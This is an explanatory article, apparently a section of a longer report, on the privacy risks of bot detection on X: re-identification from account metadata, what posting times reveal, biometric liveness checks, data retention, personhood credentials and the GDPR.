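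Identifying an account in this way matters most when somebody publishes tweets without names. If a research group released anonymous posts about depression but left in each account's creation time, anyone with a copy of the public profiles could match the times and recover the user names. The accounts may or may not show their owners' real names.

The researchers suggested that the method could also reveal several accounts belonging to one person. Their results don't support this, since a person's second account has its own creation time and followers.

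### Why rounding gave little protection

The same study tested whether rounding the numbers, such as 1,592 to 1,600 or 31 to 30, would hide an account. In groups of 1,000 accounts, accuracy was still above 95% after the researchers altered 60% of the training data, and they concluded that obfuscation was ineffective.

That test was too easy for the attacker because, with 60% of the records rounded, each account still had about 56 exact ones, which is plenty to find a match. The researchers found that protection became significant only when they rounded every record, which is what anybody releasing data would do. One of the three algorithms lost accuracy steeply with 20% of the records rounded, but an attacker would use another.

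Removing an account's creation time would protect privacy more than rounding a few counts. It may make a bot detector only slightly worse, since Katyal's combined classifier did almost as well without account age.

### Sleep, time zone and religion

Tavares and Faisal sorted accounts by type using their posting hours, which can also show when a person is usually awake and whether they post at work. Personal accounts in their study tweeted from about 7 a.m. to midnight, according to The Conversation.

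An observer can often work out the person's time zone as well. Suppose an account is silent from 5:00 to 12:00 Universal Time every day. Its owner may sleep from midnight to 7:00 in a place five hours behind, such as New York in winter, or may be a Londoner who works late and sleeps until noon. Clock changes can distinguish the two. In 2026, American clocks went forward on March 8 and British clocks on March 29, so between those dates a New Yorker's silent period, but not a Londoner's, would have started an hour earlier in Universal Time.

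Timestamps can reveal more sensitive facts too. An account that posts nothing from sunset on Friday until Saturday night every week probably belongs to an observant Jew, even if no post mentions religion.

These inferences require an account that posts often. A person who posts three times a week leaves no visible pattern of sleep, and scheduled posts can create a false one. But the longest daily gap between posts, which helps a detector recognize a nurse on changing shifts as human, also shows fairly directly when the nurse sleeps, so using it for detection reveals that information too.

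### What the words reveal

Perez and colleagues cite earlier researchers who inferred age, gender, political orientation and mood from the text of posts. A program often doesn't need to infer health information, because people write about their diagnoses and treatment.

Text can also connect accounts that share no metadata. Someone who opens a second account starts without their old followers but still uses the same spelling, punctuation and favorite phrases. Short posts limit how well this works. Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer looked for changes in writing style to find repurposed accounts, but missed most of the popular ones.

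When only public posts are available, their text usually reveals more about a person than their timing. However, people choose to publish the text, and probably don't think of the timestamps as a record of their sleep. A classifier that checks public posts for repeated templates reveals little that a follower couldn't see, but one that estimates political views to find propaganda bots creates new information about every person it checks.

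The comparison between posts and activity records changes when a platform uses data that only it has. According to X's *Privacy Policy* (2026), X collects the contents, recipients and times of direct messages, but only metadata for encrypted ones. It also logs access times, pages visited and search terms, including those typed but not submitted. Access times can show when someone who never posts is awake, and unsubmitted searches can be more private than anything the person has published.

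X's *Data processing legal bases* lists direct messages and log data among the information it may use for security, including fighting spam. This doesn't show that X's bot detectors process the text of private messages. If they did, the usual argument for using timing instead of text would be much stronger, since a count of messages per hour exposes less than their contents. Even then, the times and recipients of messages would show who talks to whom late at night.

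### How much data each detector needs

The detectors differ greatly in how much they need to know about an account, and some also need data about other people:

| Detector | Data about the account | Data about others |
|---|---|---|
| BotometerLite | One profile record | None |
| Katyal's combined classifier | One profile record and one tweet | None |
| Chu and colleagues' entropy score | Times of more than 100 tweets | None |
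| Clark and colleagues' text classifier | Text of about 50 tweets or more | None |
| Botometer | Profile and 200 tweets with their times | Up to 100 tweets that mention the account, and facts about its contacts |
| Digital DNA | Types of up to 3,200 tweets, in order | The same for every account in the comparison |
| DeBot | Several hours of activity | The same for every account in the comparison |
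| RTbust | Two timestamps per retweet over two weeks | The same for every account in the comparison |

The table covers only what each detector needs to check an account. Training a classifier takes data about thousands more.

A profile record contains the least data, but it includes the fields that best identified accounts in the metadata study. This matters mainly when researchers share a training dataset with only the names removed, because profiles on X are already public and include the user name.

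Detectors that look for groups of accounts expose the records of many people who have done nothing suspicious. RTbust, for example, needs people's records as much as bots' records to identify which accounts stand out.

X collects data that outside researchers never had, including IP addresses, device identifiers, installed apps and battery levels. A hundred accounts on phones that are always fully charged, for example, might belong to a bot farm. This data could catch a bot that writes fluently and posts on a human schedule, but it also links a person's pseudonymous account to the phone they use for everything else.

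### Faces and fingerprints in a liveness check

When X asks a flagged user for a liveness check, the data it receives depend on the option the user chooses. With a selfie video, X receives footage of the user's face. With Face ID, the phone compares the face with a stored mathematical model. Apple says this happens in the Secure Enclave, a protected part of the device's hardware. According to Apple's *Face ID & Privacy* (2025), the face data never leave the device, and an app receives only the result of the check. The hand wave that X plans to add could be less intrusive than a selfie, as Hutchinson notes, though the camera may still record the user's face.

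The only sentence on biometric data in X's privacy policy of July 2026 allows X to collect and use them, with the user's consent, for "safety, security, and identification purposes". In May, ConductAtlas' *Biometric Data and Government ID Collection* (2026) recorded wording that gave facial features and voice prints as examples. Neither clause states how long X keeps the data. Amnesty International's *X's new policy risks violating right to privacy for millions* (2023) had already objected that X didn't clearly explain how it would store biometric data or prevent their misuse.

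X gives more detail about identity checks, in which a user submits a selfie and a government document. Its contractor Persona may keep the selfie, the image of the document and the data extracted from it for 30 days, which X says gives users time to appeal. If people earn money through X, it stores their full name, a scrambled version of their document number and, where possible, their address for as long as they take part. X's *ID Verification Policy & Privacy* (2025) mentions protection against spam as a possible future use of these checks. The 30-day limit may not cover liveness selfies, because a liveness check doesn't require a document.

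Checking a user's face on their phone protects their data but gives X weaker evidence. Face ID confirms that an enrolled user of the phone is present, so one operator could approve 100 accounts with the same face. X could prevent this by limiting the number of accounts per phone, but it would then have to record which accounts share a phone.

### Keeping less data

The simplest way to reduce exposure is to delete data sooner. In *How are we using facial recognition technology to confirm your identity?*, Meta promises to delete the mathematical representation of a face as soon as the comparison ends. Meta also reserves the right to recreate it from the selfie for testing, so it must keep some selfies for longer. Under an earlier version of X's *ID Verification Policy & Privacy*, a different contractor, Au10tix, had to delete images of identity documents within 72 hours. The limit is now 30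 days, which leaves the data exposed for longer but gives wrongly rejected users more time to appeal.

According to VPNOverview, X's 2023 policy generally allowed it to keep usage data for up to 18 months, and longer for security reasons. Most of the detectors in the table need less data than that. The text classifiers of Clark and colleagues and of Trokhymovych and colleagues worked well with 50 posts or fewer.

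A time limit would still let some bots escape detection. At one post a week, an account takes almost a year to produce 50 posts, and a 30-day record would contain four or five. A platform with only 30 days of data couldn't tell that an account had been inactive for three years before it began promoting cryptocurrency. It could keep a summary of older activity, such as the date of the last activity, and delete the rest.

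### Coarser timestamps

Rounding timestamps can hide evidence of a bot while still exposing a person's habits. The invented Account B, introduced at the start, makes 24 posts exactly 8 minutes apart from 9:00 each day. With times rounded down to the hour, its record shows eight posts at 9:00, seven at 10:00, eight at 11:00 and one at 12:00. A talkative person might leave the same record. The rounding hides the 8-minute interval that identified the account as a bot, but hourly times would still show when a human user sleeps. Rounding to the day would hide sleep too, along with nearly everything else that a timing detector measures.

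Some detectors, such as those that calculate an entropy score, need only the exact gaps between posts, so it would be better to keep those and discard the clock times. An observer could still add up the gaps in order and find a long pause every night, but wouldn't know the time zone. If the platform also deleted the gaps after calculating the score, the observer couldn't find the pauses either.

This would not suit every detector. Discarding the hour would have cost Tavares and Faisal's classifier about 19 percentage points of accuracy.

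### Computing on the device and sharing models

A phone could also calculate the timing score and send X only the result, much as Face ID does. But a bot operator who controls the phone could send a false score. Secure hardware could certify the calculation, but that would exclude people with older devices and might give X another way to recognize a phone. Bots that post through the API may not use a phone.

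Federated training lets several organizations build a bot detector together while each keeps the posts and profiles it collected. In FedACK, a system from 2023, each participant trains a detector on its own accounts and improves it using a shared generator, a model that learns what account data look like across all participants.

FedACK reported higher accuracy than earlier federated methods, but that comparison doesn't show how much accuracy a platform would lose by not pooling the data. Shared models can also leak information about the accounts used to train them. Above all, federated training would do little to protect the privacy of X's users from X itself, which already holds all their data in one place. It would help most if platforms wanted to cooperate without sharing their users' records.

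### Proving personhood without a name

A personhood credential would let a user prove that they are a person without revealing which person. An issuer, such as a government office, checks each applicant once and gives them a digital credential. The user's device then produces a cryptographic proof that it holds a valid credential. X could verify the proof without learning the holder's name. The proof can also include a code for each user that is always the same on X but different on every other site, so X could limit the number of accounts per person without tracking anybody elsewhere.

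This would replace the selfie, and people could still post at any hour and in any style. But a holder can sell or lend the credential, or use it honestly and then let a program write the posts. People without documents might not get one, and an issuer could shut its critics out of several platforms by refusing or withdrawing their credentials.

A strict limit of one account per person would also conflict with X's policy, which lets people have several accounts for different parts of their identity. If a teacher used the same code for a professional account and an anonymous political account, X could tell that they have the same owner. Allowing each person five unlinked codes would avoid this, but would also let every dishonest person run five bots. None of the studies of Twitter bots measured how many bots such a system would stop.

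### European data protection rules

The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers information about identifiable people, which includes data from most pseudonymous accounts. Article 4 defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects such as behavior, reliability or location. A bot score for a human user probably counts as profiling, whether it comes from text or timestamps. Article 5 requires a platform to keep data in identifiable form no longer than necessary and to collect no more than it needs, so X would have to justify using private messages if public posts worked just as well.

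Under Article 6, processing also needs a legal basis. For European users, X relies on "contractual necessity" for its anti-spam measures, meaning that it can't provide the service without them. In a 2023 case against Meta, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this basis narrowly and required the processing to be objectively indispensable. If X relied on its "legitimate interests" instead, users would have a right to object under Article 21.

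Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. A request to wave at a camera probably isn't serious enough, but permanently suspending an account that somebody depends on for income could be. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, but the user must be able to contest them and have a person intervene. Adding a nominal human reviewer may not be enough to avoid Article 22. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the Court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning might apply to a bot score that moderators almost always follow.

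Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to data about health, religion and political opinions, and the EU Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this includes data that reveal such facts indirectly. The article makes an exception for facts that people have clearly made public themselves. This would cover a user who writes "I voted Green", but it is harder to apply to a political view that a classifier has inferred from word choice, or to a religion inferred from a user not posting on Saturdays.

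Biometric data fall under Article 9 when a company uses them to identify a particular person. Matching a selfie with a passport clearly qualifies. A program that checks only whether a living face is in front of the camera, without comparing it with any other face, may not. Where Article 9 applies, X would normally need explicit consent. That consent must be freely given, which is doubtful if users who refuse a face scan lose their accounts. X would be in a stronger position if every flagged user could choose a check that requires no face data.
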